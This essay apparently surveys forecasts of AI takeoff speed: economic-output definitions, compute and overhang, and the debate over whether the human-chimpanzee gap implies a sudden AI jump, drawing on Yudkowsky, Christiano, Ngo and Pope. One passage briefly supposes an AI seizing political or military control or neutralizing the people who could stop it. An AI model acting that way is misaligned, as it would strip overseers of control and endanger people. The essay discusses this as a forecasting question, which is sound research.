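# Scaling, Overhang and Human Evolution in Forecasts of AI Takeoff Speed

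## What takeoff speed means and which arguments bear on it

In AI forecasts, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some writers define it by effects instead, as the time from modest to transformative influence on the world. Takeoff speed is how long the period lasts. Guesses range from minutes to centuries, and the difference matters because a government can watch what happens, legislate and correct its errors over ten years but not over a weekend.

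Takeoff speed is separate from the date when human-level AI arrives, and the field calls forecasts of such dates "timelines". A forecaster might expect human-level AI in 2028 followed by eight years of steady improvement, which is an early date with a fairly slow takeoff, or nothing of the kind before 2050 and then a leap within weeks, which is a late date with a fast takeoff. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts dates and speeds separately, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) announced tentative plans to revise both every quarter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research institute RAND, also distinguishes takeoff from diffusion, meaning how quickly existing abilities change the economy. AI could improve rapidly inside a laboratory while hospitals and factories carried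 on much as before.

### Why a "slow" takeoff can be fast

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they take. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he counted a takeoff as slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Other writers care more about whether progress is continuous, meaning roughly where past trends would have put it, or discontinuous, meaning far above them. The answer depends on which trend is used. Light-emitting diodes, for example, appeared around 1960 and improved drastically in the 1990s, so a chart of diode efficiency alone shows a sudden climb, while a chart of lighting efficiency in general shows a fairly steady rise.

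The most widely adopted definition comes from *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. A four-year doubling needs about 19% a year and a one-year doubling needs 100%, so even a slow takeoff would involve growth far faster than the world economy has ever had. AI Impacts searched history for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a span four times as long. It found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Output estimates for periods that remote are shaky, but if they are even roughly right, the slower doubling has nearly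 always come first.

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody builds it first, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would already transform the world. AI that can push growth to 50% a year should therefore arrive some years before AI that can push it to 100%. In a shorter post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he writes that the two camps disagree mostly about the time before powerful AI exists, and in particular about how much weaker systems will have changed the world by then.

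*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Tom Davidson, who built a detailed model of a "slow" takeoff in 2023, thinks "slow" is a misnomer. His model predicts that it will take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI will follow within a year. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo similarly says that Christiano's continuous takeoff happens much faster than any mainstream view allows.

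A slow takeoff might also produce superhuman AI sooner than a fast one. Raemon (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, points out that AI helps to build its successors throughout a smooth takeoff, while in a sharp one it contributes little to its own development until near the end. Suppose superhuman AI is ten years of research away at the present pace. In the sharp case, researchers work unaided for nine years and AI then finishes the last year's work in a week, for a total of just over nine years. In the smooth case, researchers work at the normal pace for two years, at double pace for the next two, and at four times the pace after that. They do six years' worth of work in the first four years and the remaining four years' worth in one more, so superhuman AI arrives after five years.

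The example holds the total amount of work fixed, which is open to challenge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a fast takeoff, has objected that the two sides can't assume the same moment when superintelligence comes within reach, because that moment depends on how ability grows. If progress is smooth because every step is difficult, much more than ten years' worth of work may remain. Raemon holds the "sooner" claim only weakly, which seems about right, and would replace "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", which mean much the same as "continuous" and "discontinuous".

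### Trouble with output as a measure

Some forecasters don't want to measure takeoff by economic output, mainly because an AI system might gain political or military control, or neutralize the people who could stop it, before anyone has redesigned products and built the factories that would raise output. In a loose historical parallel, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world output did not clearly accelerate until the nineteenth century. Yudkowsky mainly expects growth to stay at an ordinary 5% a year until AI kills everyone, in which case Christiano's test would never produce a result. Sarma and colleagues argue only that definitions based on ability and on output give different takeoff speeds if ability grows quickly inside laboratories before deployment.

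Gradual progress in AI can also produce a sudden rise in economic output. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but is too small a part of the economy to show up in output until just before it becomes transformative. A reply beneath the post considers a case where AI substitutes perfectly for human labor and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of the economy comes when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the four years before that, AI output rose from almost nothing to 100% of human output, so the economy had already doubled and the takeoff counts as slow. The result depends on the growth rate. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the economy would first double within a year when AI output went from 12.5% to 125% of human output. In the preceding four years, AI would have added only about an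 eighth to total output, so this equally smooth growth would not count as a slow takeoff.

Output is also hard to measure when prices fall unevenly. If AI can make half the goods, by value, in a $100 basket and their prices fall tenfold, the basket costs $55. If their prices fall ten-thousandfold, it costs about $50, so the further thousandfold fall lowers the total by only about $5. Ordinary accounting gaps add to the problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in August 2026 that official figures understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the country, and that the gap could widen to 2 points by 2028.

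The timing objection seems to me the one that matters to anyone worried about losing control of AI. Statisticians could in principle resolve the others.

People have kept using the test anyway, largely because it includes specific numbers, which allowed the forecasting site Metaculus to base a question on it.

### Compute and overhang

In arguments about takeoff speed, compute means the amount of calculation a system uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the amount used to create a model, and inference compute is the amount used to run it afterwards. If a laboratory trains a model for 100 days on 1,000 chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP a second, the training compute is about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the finished model needs 10^12 FLOP to produce a word, a 1,000-word answer takes 10^15 FLOP, or one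 second of one chip's time. According to Sarma and colleagues, the training compute of leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new training method gets the same result from a third of the computation, 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP with that method are equivalent to about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP with the old one. A laboratory with four times the chips and a method three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute.

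A hardware overhang is existing computing power that a new AI system or method could use immediately. When training ends in the example above, the 1,000 chips are free, and together they can produce a million words a second. If a human-level worker thinks at ten words a second, the laboratory goes from no such workers to 100,000 without buying more hardware.

An algorithmic overhang exists when a better method would bring large gains in ability on existing hardware. Suppose that training a human-level AI by present methods would take 10^27 FLOP, more than a hundred times what the 1,000 chips can do in 100 days. If someone finds a method that needs 200 times less computation, the same chips can finish the training in about 58 days. They could have done this earlier if anyone had known the method. The two kinds of overhang often occur together, since a better method may be what puts idle hardware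 to use.

### The arguments from human evolution, scaling and overhang

The hominid argument infers a rapid rise of AI from the rapid rise of humans over other apes. Humans differ only slightly from chimpanzees genetically, but only humans developed science and came to dominate the planet. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* calls this the usual evidence for discontinuous progress. If a small biological change made such a large difference, ability may rise steeply past some point, and AI may reach that point too. The argument holds only if intelligence made humans successful, evolution favored intelligence throughout, and AI improves in a sufficiently similar way. Christiano rejects the second condition because he thinks the rise was sudden only because of a late change in what evolution selected for.

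The scaling hypothesis, which the essayist Gwern Branwen defended at length in 2020, is the claim that general intelligence emerges from simple neural networks given enough size, data and compute. It draws on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. In these formulas, multiplying an input by a given factor cuts the reducible part of the error by a constant fraction. For example, if ten times the compute takes that part from 2.0 to 1.8, the next tenfold increase takes it to 1.62. Sarma and colleagues call these laws remarkably consistent. Steady growth in compute should therefore bring a steady fall in error, which favors continuous takeoff. But no one has a formula that relates prediction error to the ability to do a scientist's job, and a small drop in error might bring a large rise in that ability.

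An overhang could produce a sudden jump in ability even if ability depends smoothly on resources, because somebody may find a way to use a large stock that was lying idle. Andy Jones argued in 2020 that AI might have a hardware overhang. *AI Takeoff*, an encyclopedia entry on the subject, lists large resource overhangs and the chimpanzee comparison among Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking a sudden takeoff more likely. However, companies that can profit from AI may not leave many resources idle. The argument for a software intelligence explosion, meaning self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with a fixed stock of chips, is closely related. In this scenario, AI systems improve the algorithms, which makes the systems better researchers, so the gain comes from this loop as well as from any unused capacity at the start.

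### How much should evolution count?

A long essay on evolutionary analogies, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2021, raised the question of how much such analogies should count beside scaling and overhang. Its author listed fourteen comparisons between evolution and AI, labeled each a likeness or a difference, and scored confidence in each label out of five. The suddenness of human intelligence got a four as a likeness. The highest score, a five, went to the difference that AI systems can copy themselves, run on faster hardware and perhaps rewrite their own code, while animals cannot. The scores measure only confidence in the labels, and even a good likeness may be weak evidence about takeoff speed. The author reported no strong opinion on how much the analogies should count, but said that much depends on how convincing one finds the differences.

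The essay's more useful contribution is to sort the comparisons into three levels. Steven Byrnes, who writes on AI safety and neuroscience, had already distinguished an outer algorithm, which searches, from the inner algorithm it finds, which learns. For humans, evolution did the searching by trying out brains, and the learner it found is the human brain. For AI, researchers search by trying out designs, and the learner is whatever system they end up with. The essay adds a third level for effects, meaning what the learner goes on to do in the world.

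Human dominance is an observed effect, and it bears on AI only if its cause lies in the search (evolution) or the learner (the brain) and AI shares that cause. Perhaps brains crossed a threshold of size or organization, in which case artificial learners might cross it too. Or perhaps evolution began to reward intelligence only late. In that case the suddenness came from the search, and AI research may never reproduce it, because researchers have wanted useful systems from the start. The essay leans towards treating effects as the level that matters most, because policy has to deal with them. That is a good reason to forecast effects but a poor reason to use them as evidence, since two processes can have similar effects and nothing relevant in common.

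Sorting the arguments this way also makes it harder to weight them as if they were independent. If a human brain is essentially an ape brain with more neurons, the human jump is a case of scaling, and a forecaster who counts human evolution and scaling as separate evidence counts the same fact twice. If the jump came from a store of learnable skills that no earlier species could pass on and build up, it looks more like an overhang, and its relevance to AI depends on whether a comparable untapped store exists now.

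## The argument that human evolution shows a sudden jump

Yudkowsky worked out the hominid argument in blog posts during a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, and revised it five years later in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). One of the posts, *Surprised by Brains* (2008), is a dialogue between two observers who have watched life evolve and have just noticed hominids starting to talk. The believer predicts that brains will design complex machines within centuries, while natural selection needs hundreds of thousands of years. The skeptic answers that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing this. The skeptic adds that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with hominids, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The skeptic's prediction fails completely, even though most of the skeptic's remarks sound reasonable.

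### The case in five premises

The dialogue, the report and another post, *Hard Takeoff* (2008), together contain an argument with five premises:

1. Humans and chimpanzees are closely related. They share about 95% of their DNA, their lines separated only a few million years ago, and their brains have nearly all the same parts.
2. They differ enormously in power. Humans landed on the Moon.
3. Improvements to the brain therefore did not bring smaller and smaller returns on the way from apes to humans, and the returns may have jumped at some threshold.
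4. This pattern comes from the problem of building a mind and not from the way natural selection works, so engineers will also find the stretch from ape to human comparatively short.
5. The difficulty does not rise sharply just above the human level.

If all five premises hold, AI that reaches roughly the level of an ape should soon reach human level and keep improving. Yudkowsky expects AI that improves itself to progress even faster, but the premises don't depend on that.

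Most of the evidence concerns premise 3. By Yudkowsky's rough dates, the small-brained *Australopithecus* appeared 3.2 million years before *Homo erectus*, which appeared 1.8 million years before *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the second interval should have been far longer than the first. These species are arbitrary points in the fossil record, so Yudkowsky also cites tools, campfires, throat shapes and brain sizes, which seem to have changed at a steady or slightly rising pace.

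He finds further support in the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19%. If further thinking were worth little, natural selection would have favored smaller brains that used less energy. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's while their workings improved, so additional thinking must have remained worth the energy it required.

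Competition among hominids probably came to depend more on brains than on other organs. If natural selection acted on brains a thousand times more strongly after *Homo erectus*, progress over time may have looked steady even as each unit of selection achieved less and less. Yudkowsky answers this objection with two formulas from population genetics. A mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. With a 0.03% advantage, it has a 0.06% chance and takes about 87,500 generations, so brains would hardly have evolved if returns per mutation had fallen that far. However, the formulas measure a mutation's benefit in offspring rather than thinking ability.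 If hominids preferred clever mates, a tiny gain in thinking might have brought a large gain in offspring, and Yudkowsky grants that gains of that kind wouldn't carry over to AI.

Stronger selection also removes much of the evidence for a threshold, because steady returns and much more selection would be enough to explain the whole rise. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can confidently infer increasing returns from it. In *Hard Takeoff* he had written only that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a threshold, because a few million years leave time for a good deal of complex adaptation. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, another post from the debate, he guesses that one improvement led to the next, so that the ability to model other individuals, for example, led to better self-modeling, which made further improvements possible. Natural selection can work at a constant pace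 through such a series and still produce what looks like a leap.

The argument rests on one species. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the same comparison, raises the question of whether the pattern holds for other pairs, such as chimpanzees and leopards. Chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards but don't rule over them, and leopards sometimes eat chimpanzees. A believer in thresholds can reply that chimpanzees are still below the threshold, while a skeptic can reply that human dominance has causes besides individual intelligence, such as the accumulation of culture. Quintin Pope credits the human jump to this accumulation in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

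The skeptic's reply could also undermine premise 5. If the large gain came from becoming able to accumulate knowledge at all, it may have been a one-time gain that AI can't repeat above the human level. Yudkowsky suggests that humans may have only barely gained this ability, since they exchange knowledge slowly in words, while AIs might copy whole skills from one another. But he concedes that the first 1% of such an ability might be worth more than the remaining 99%.

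### The step from apes to AI

The first three premises are about animals, and premise 4 extends the argument to AI. Yudkowsky supports premise 4 by arguing that engineers can do whatever natural selection can do, and more easily, because they can plan. For example, freely rotating wheels are efficient, but very few have evolved because they have hardly any useful intermediate forms. An engineer can picture the finished wheel and build towards it. Each stage in building a mind should therefore be easier for engineers than it was for evolution.

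Yudkowsky compares the stages of human evolution with one another. He would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to get from there to *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce a brain as good as that of *Homo erectus* and under two million to do the rest. He argues that someone who could build a *Homo erectus* would already have built nearly every part of a human brain, and he compares what remains to the icing on a cake.

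The comparison assumes that engineers will build something like an ape before they reach human level. In a footnote, Yudkowsky writes that if the 80-and-90-year history did come about, he would conclude that engineers had matched *Homo erectus* without building anything resembling one, much as chess programs beat people without thinking like them. AI has developed in roughly that way. In 2021, when he and Christiano debated takeoff speeds in writing, Yudkowsky described OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as better than a chimpanzee at a wide variety of text problems, but less deeply general. A system like that has some of the abilities that set humans apart from apes, but lacks most of the general intelligence that apes already have, so the ratio of evolutionary times is of little use in predicting how long the rest will take.

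Luck could also have made the change from ape to human look easier than it was, because even if intelligence almost never evolves, observers exist only on the planets where it did. Yudkowsky answers with a result of Hanson's. If a planet completes a series of very unlikely steps, those steps should be spaced roughly evenly across its history, even if some are much harder than others. The change from ape to human took a few million years out of some four billion, which is too short for one of these steps. Any great stroke of luck probably came earlier, perhaps with the first living things or the first multicellular ones.

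Hanson raised a different objection in a comment on *Surprised by Brains*. Chimpanzees couldn't acquire the hominids' improvements because useful genes rarely cross from one species to another. But people copy one another's inventions, and Hanson asked why AIs wouldn't do the same. Yudkowsky replied that even if AIs did, a human couldn't install an improved cortex. This exchange bears on how far one AI would get ahead of everyone else, but has little to do with how quickly the best AI improves.

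A caveat in *Hard Takeoff* is a more serious problem for the argument from human evolution. Human ancestors may have changed in motivation, with more curious individuals putting the brainpower they already had to new uses. In that case, Yudkowsky writes, AI wouldn't show the same jump, and it would be more effective at early stages than evolutionary history suggests.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano made a more general version of this point ten years later in *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that natural selection has mainly selected chimpanzees for abilities that overlap only partly with the ones that made humans powerful, such as developing technology, doing science and accumulating culture. So it shouldn't be surprising if a few simple changes would make a chimpanzee much better at inventing things or learning from others.

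Natural selection can also quickly start to favor different traits, because a change in an animal or its surroundings changes which skills are useful. If a dog breeder selects for speed for a hundred generations and then switches to obedience, obedience will rise steeply within a few generations of the switch. The earlier dogs were disobedient because the breeder had ignored the trait, so their disobedience isn't evidence that obedience is hard to breed. Similarly, Christiano thinks chimpanzees are "nearly useless because they aren't optimized to be useful".

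One might object that evolution always selects for fitness, and that taking over the planet is very good for fitness. Christiano answers that natural selection has no foresight, so it can't favor a skill for its value to distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, and those who teach others what they know gain hardly anything from it, even though their group gains a great deal.

AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all the time. Christiano expects steady improvement in whatever people select for, while the features they ignore may change abruptly, as ignored features often do in other technologies. If generality is very useful, developers will accept higher costs or slower systems to get it, so it will appear early and in a weak form. An AI at the chimpanzee stage would then already be useful, and a nearly useless system would not suddenly become immensely powerful late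 in development.

Christiano also puts a limit on how much the human case can count as evidence. Suppose the sudden rise of humans was certain if ability by its nature comes in leaps, and had a 50% chance of happening through a change in selection if ability grows smoothly. The rise was then at most twice as likely with leaps as with smooth growth, so it can at most double the odds of leaps. Someone who started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, could go up to 33%. If the chance of a suitable change in selection was only 5%, the odds could go up twentyfold, and the same person could end at 83%.

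Much therefore depends on how plausible the changed-selection explanation was before anyone looked at the outcome. Yudkowsky thinks that explanations that explain away the few awkward cases often deserve a low prior probability. He calls Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance, namely that circumstances were different, so perhaps things will go smoothly this time.

He concedes that generality should follow a somewhat different course when people select for it directly, and that the first general AI may well be weaker than the first humans were. But he argues that natural selection produced humans, who could eventually build nuclear plants, by adding a fairly small number of genes to an animal suited to a chimpanzee's life. Small changes must therefore be able to have very broad effects, whatever evolution was selecting for. An early, weak start also doesn't guarantee years of gradual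 improvement, since the developers might soon run the system on a hundred times as much hardware.

Christiano can accept that such changes exist, and his reply starts by assuming that simple changes would make chimpanzees far more capable. But he doubts that developers who want useful systems would leave such changes undiscovered until late in AI development.

### Ngo's counter-reply

Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) questions both halves of Christiano's reply. Ngo starts by observing that chimpanzees have good general cognitive skills, such as memory, and good social skills, but seriously lack cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. Even parrots, which can pronounce words easily, have nothing like a simple language. Ngo considers three explanations and gives each a very rough probability of being the most important.

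| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's credence | What would follow for AI |
|---|---|---|
| It is not very useful until other skills are near the human level | 40% | Usefulness may jump even if developers always select for it |
| Natural selection does not directly favor it | 45% | The human jump is weak evidence, as Christiano argues |
| It is too complex to acquire until other skills are near the human level | 15% | AI may gain new skills quickly once it has the ones they depend on |

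Ngo gives a combined 55% to the two explanations that favor a sudden rise in AI, so he leans only slightly against Christiano here. To support the idea that culture was not yet useful, he cites Lewis and Laland's work on how accurately animals copy one another. If the chance of copying a skill correctly rises from 90% to 95%, the skill passes through twice as many individuals, on average, before someone gets it wrong. Small gains in other abilities might therefore make culture much more valuable.

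The argument for an oversight by natural selection is that selection on individuals might not reward the first steps toward language. A speaker needs a listener, listeners need some protection against lies, and neither can count on the other to return a favor. Ngo points out that many kinds of altruism overcame similar obstacles, for example by starting within families, so it is odd that early forms of culture did not. He still gives the oversight explanation the highest credence, because he can imagine a few thousand years of deliberate breeding producing chimpanzees with useful cultural skills. On complexity, he mentions the sophisticated way human infants acquire language, which may have required a good deal of general intelligence beforehand.

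Even if evolution did miss something simple, AI researchers may miss things too. Ngo points out that the field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the networks' limitations. He doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it.

Researchers may also know which ability they want but be unable to select for it. People choose a neural network's general design, data and training objective, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers to do better on that objective. If good feedback is scarce or the right environment is hard to build, the procedure may reward something other than the intended ability, which Ngo calls capabilities misspecification. For example, a company might train an AI on whatever demanding tasks are easiest to measure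 and hope that the skills carry over, as he says happened with GPT-3. An ability that nobody is training directly could then rise suddenly, as culture did in hominids.

Christiano had already accepted that selection often shifts in this way within a single training process, but not across the field as a whole. Ngo finds that plausible for the past, but he expects misspecification to become a bigger problem as systems become more sophisticated, for roughly the same reasons many people expect AI systems' goals to become harder to control.

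Misspecification is a better objection to Christiano's reply than oversight, because the reply depends much more on what people select for than on how skillfully they do it. Researchers who overlook many good ideas can still make steadily more useful systems, as long as the ideas they find are numerous and mostly small. If training doesn't select for usefulness, his contrast with evolution fails. Even then, developers test each finished model and keep the methods that gave useful results, so an ability can go unselected only until somebody tests for it or tries to sell it. The possible size of a jump then depends largely on how much more powerful each new model is than the last.

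Ngo himself gives a reason why the economic value of AI might rise fairly steadily despite oversights. People can fill in for whatever an AI lacks, so a program that does half a job well is already worth money, whereas an animal has to do everything it needs to survive by itself.

Ngo also put numbers on his two doubts, giving 50% to there being simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% to humans continually pursuing all simple yet powerful changes to their AIs. Christiano's reply doesn't require developers to pursue *all* such changes, because progress can be steady as long as they don't leave a very large one untouched for long. Multiplying the two figures, which also assumes they are independent, would therefore be too harsh in giving his reply a 15% chance of being right. Ngo didn't multiply them. He called Christiano's argument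 plausible but "far from fully convincing", and writing the post moved him only slightly towards a very fast takeoff.

### What the human case can still support

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest as a claim about returns. The human case is good evidence that, at least up to the human level, each step up in intelligence doesn't need exponentially more resources than the one before. It also shows that a fairly small change to a mind can have enormous effects. But it doesn't establish how fast an AI takeoff would be. A few million years is short only by the standards of evolution, and converting it into engineering time requires premise 4, which Yudkowsky supports with reasons but no measurements.

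Christiano's reply removes much of the remaining case for a threshold, since a change in selection could explain the same facts. The reply is less secure as a forecast of smooth progress, because it assumes that what developers reward stays close to what makes a system powerful. Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

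Yudkowsky points out that chimpanzees have at least 95% of human brain technology but less than 10% of the human impact on the world. If AI follows that pattern, the last systems before human level will change the world very little, contrary to what Christiano expects.

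## Culture as the explanation of the human jump

Chimpanzees could be good learners and still never advance as a species if each one has to learn nearly everything afresh. Quintin Pope builds on this idea in the 2023 essay that attributes the human jump to accumulated culture. The "sharp left turn" in its title is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields and the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect such a moment often cite human evolution, but Pope argues that they shouldn't, because the human jump had a specific cause that AI development doesn't share.

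### The learning that death erased

Pope compares natural selection, which slightly changes a species' genes each generation, with learning, which changes each animal's brain in a huge number of small steps over its life. When the animal dies, what it learned is lost, and only the genetic change remains. Humans partly escaped this loss by passing some of what they know to the young, who add to it and pass it on in turn.

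In a rough estimate, Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, which he considers conservative, and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. One brain then makes roughly 1.2 billion updates while natural selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in their culture, culture would gain the equivalent of about 120,000 updates per generation and advance roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes.

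The calculation treats one brain update as equal to one generation of natural selection. Pope thinks a brain update probably achieves more, but nobody has measured how the two compare, so the result is only a guess at the size of the gap between learning and evolution. The speed of learning also can't be the whole explanation. By the same arithmetic, culture would keep pace with genes if one part in 1.2 billion of what each generation learned passed to the next. A young chimpanzee that learns to crack nuts by watching its mother surely keeps more than that, yet chimpanzee technology has barely advanced.

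On this account, the human jump was the release of an overhang in which the unused resource was learning rather than hardware. Brains had been improving smoothly as they grew larger and more efficient, but this mattered little as long as what each individual learned was lost at death.

### What AI training wastes

AI developers put most of their compute into one large training run, and use small models beforehand to choose its settings. A developer who copied evolution would instead spread the compute over millions of small models, let each one learn for a billion steps, then delete them all and keep only a slight change to the design of the next batch. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, and Pope doubts that all the preparatory tuning used even as much compute as the final run. Some experimental methods contain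 a second, inner round of learning. One used 10 to 40 times more compute on the inner round, but later work got about the same performance with almost none of it.

Developers do discard earlier work, because they usually train each new model from scratch. Pope answers that each leading model uses several times as much compute as the one before, so there is little to recover. If each uses four times as much, all the earlier models together used 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3 as much as the newest. Recovering all of that work would add a third to the newest model's training, compared with the 100,000-fold gain that Pope attributes to culture.

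Pope still thinks a fast takeoff could happen in two ways. AI systems might contribute to AI research, with progress accelerating sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. Or they might seek out training data that gives them new abilities, for example by rapidly running and analyzing biological experiments, outpacing human biologists. Pope expects either route to be less abrupt than the human jump, since neither would suddenly release a process many thousands of times faster than anything before it. He also expects the second route to slow down wherever progress in a new field requires fresh experiments.

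### When copying becomes accurate enough

Pope's figures explain why culture is fast, but not why it took off in only one lineage. Part of the answer may be how accurately animals copy one another. Suppose a skill passes along a line of people, each of whom tries to teach it to the next and succeeds with probability p. It reaches the second person with probability p and the third with probability p², so the expected number of people who have it, including the first, is 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p). That gives 10 people at 90% accuracy and 20 at 95%, which is the doubling that Ngo pointed to.

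That relationship is steep but smooth. *One cultural parent makes no culture* (Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, 2010) uses a simple model to show that a threshold appears when learners can copy several people. Each learner can try to learn a skill from n different, randomly chosen members of the older generation, and each attempt succeeds with probability p if that person has the skill. While the skill is rare, the share of people who have it grows by a factor of about pn per generation. The skill spreads if pn is above 1 and dies out otherwise, much like an infectious disease.

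With two attempts, the threshold is 50% accuracy. At 49% the skill disappears. At 55% the share of people who have it settles at about a third, and at 60% it settles at more than half. In a small population, chance eventually eliminates every skill, but near the threshold a slight gain in accuracy can make a short-lived skill "virtually immortal".

The step from 90% to 95% copying accuracy is only an illustration, because Enquist and colleagues consider 90% rare even among humans. Birdsong is generally considered one of the most accurate animal traditions, and it has an error rate of 15–25% per generation. But a sociable species can make up for poor copying with repeated attempts. If each learner gets ten, an accuracy of about 23% per attempt is enough to keep a skill in 90% of the population.

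*Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) simulates groups that start with two simple traits. At each of 5,000 steps, a group invents a trait, combines two existing ones, modifies one or loses one. Complex culture built up only when losses made up half the steps or fewer, and it was far richer when they made up 40% than when they made up 50%. The rate of loss explained 75% of the variation in a combined measure of complexity and usefulness. The rate of combination explained 30%, and the rate of invention had no significant effect.

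The threshold at one half follows almost directly from arithmetic, since each step adds or removes one trait and a group that loses more than it gains ends up with almost nothing. The weak effect of invention is more informative. Lewis and Laland pointed out that nobody had data on copying accuracy in different species, so their model shows only that a small improvement in copying could have started human culture.

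Reaching the threshold may have been the hard part. In simulations for *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), cumulative culture evolved under a wide range of conditions if the animals already learned from one another and did so with more than 85% accuracy. When the animals started out learning mostly alone, the required accuracy rose to nearly 100%, because the first steps towards social learning reduced fitness. The modelers deliberately set conditions against social learning, so the simulations may exaggerate this effect. The result still gives some support to Ngo's suggestion that natural selection didn't directly favor the beginnings of culture.

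In these models, a smooth improvement in one ability can have a sudden effect without any sudden improvement in brains. This fits Pope's history well, but it is less reassuring about AI, because developers could follow a smooth trend in some ability without noticing that it was about to cross such a threshold.

### Animal culture and the archaeological record

Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, which prompted two critics to reply. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit (2023) calls Pope's history something between "speculative" and "wrong". Animals pass a lot to their young outside the genes. They teach, serve as models for imitation and hand on useful microbes, and beavers leave dams. About 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex respond both when a monkey acts and when it watches another monkey do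 the same, which looks like a lot of machinery for imitation. Animals have evolved ways around the genetic bottleneck so often that Kulveit finds it odd for such an enormous gain to have gone unused.

Kulveit suggests instead that human ancestors already used these channels as much as was worthwhile, and then something made additional knowledge more valuable. This could have been culture itself, seen as a second search process that runs across many brains, outlives all of them, and discovers things like fire, symbols and the division of labor. Kulveit imagines a world where a certain string of 128 bits works as a magic spell for anyone who repeats it exactly. People there have plenty of capacity to pass the string on, but nothing happens until somebody finds it by chance. If human culture also began with a discovery, Pope's argument no longer rules out a comparable jump in AI.

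One commenter objected that none of the animal channels carries much general knowledge without symbolic language. Kulveit replied that symbolic language is the type of innovation that can appear suddenly, because it is more like a piece of code than a quantity of data.

Research on animals mostly supports Kulveit's point that culture is widespread. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture in non-human animals* (2025), a review, reports that chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stone hammers for over 4,000 years. It also describes bighorn sheep that people moved to places where earlier herds had died out. The new herds didn't migrate at first, but over decades they migrated farther and got better at reaching fresh grass on higher ground. Two experimental papers, *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024) and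 *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), report that animals learned from others what they didn't work out alone.

In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) conclude that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans, so neither is likely to explain human success. They think the important difference is that human culture can extend to an unlimited range of things.

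This is harder to reconcile with the copying-threshold explanation than with Pope's view, and Pope had answered Kulveit along similar lines. If each generation already passes on as much as it can, the next gets a fixed head start over what its genes alone would provide, but progress is no faster than before. Chimpanzees could therefore inherit nut cracking for thousands of years without getting much beyond it. Learning also speeds up progress if the amount passed on can keep growing.

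But human culture could have become open-ended for cognitive reasons, as Morgan and Feldman themselves propose. If a fairly small change in the brain opened up an unlimited range of skills, it would look much like the threshold Yudkowsky had in mind, and Pope's explanation would no longer rule out such a threshold.

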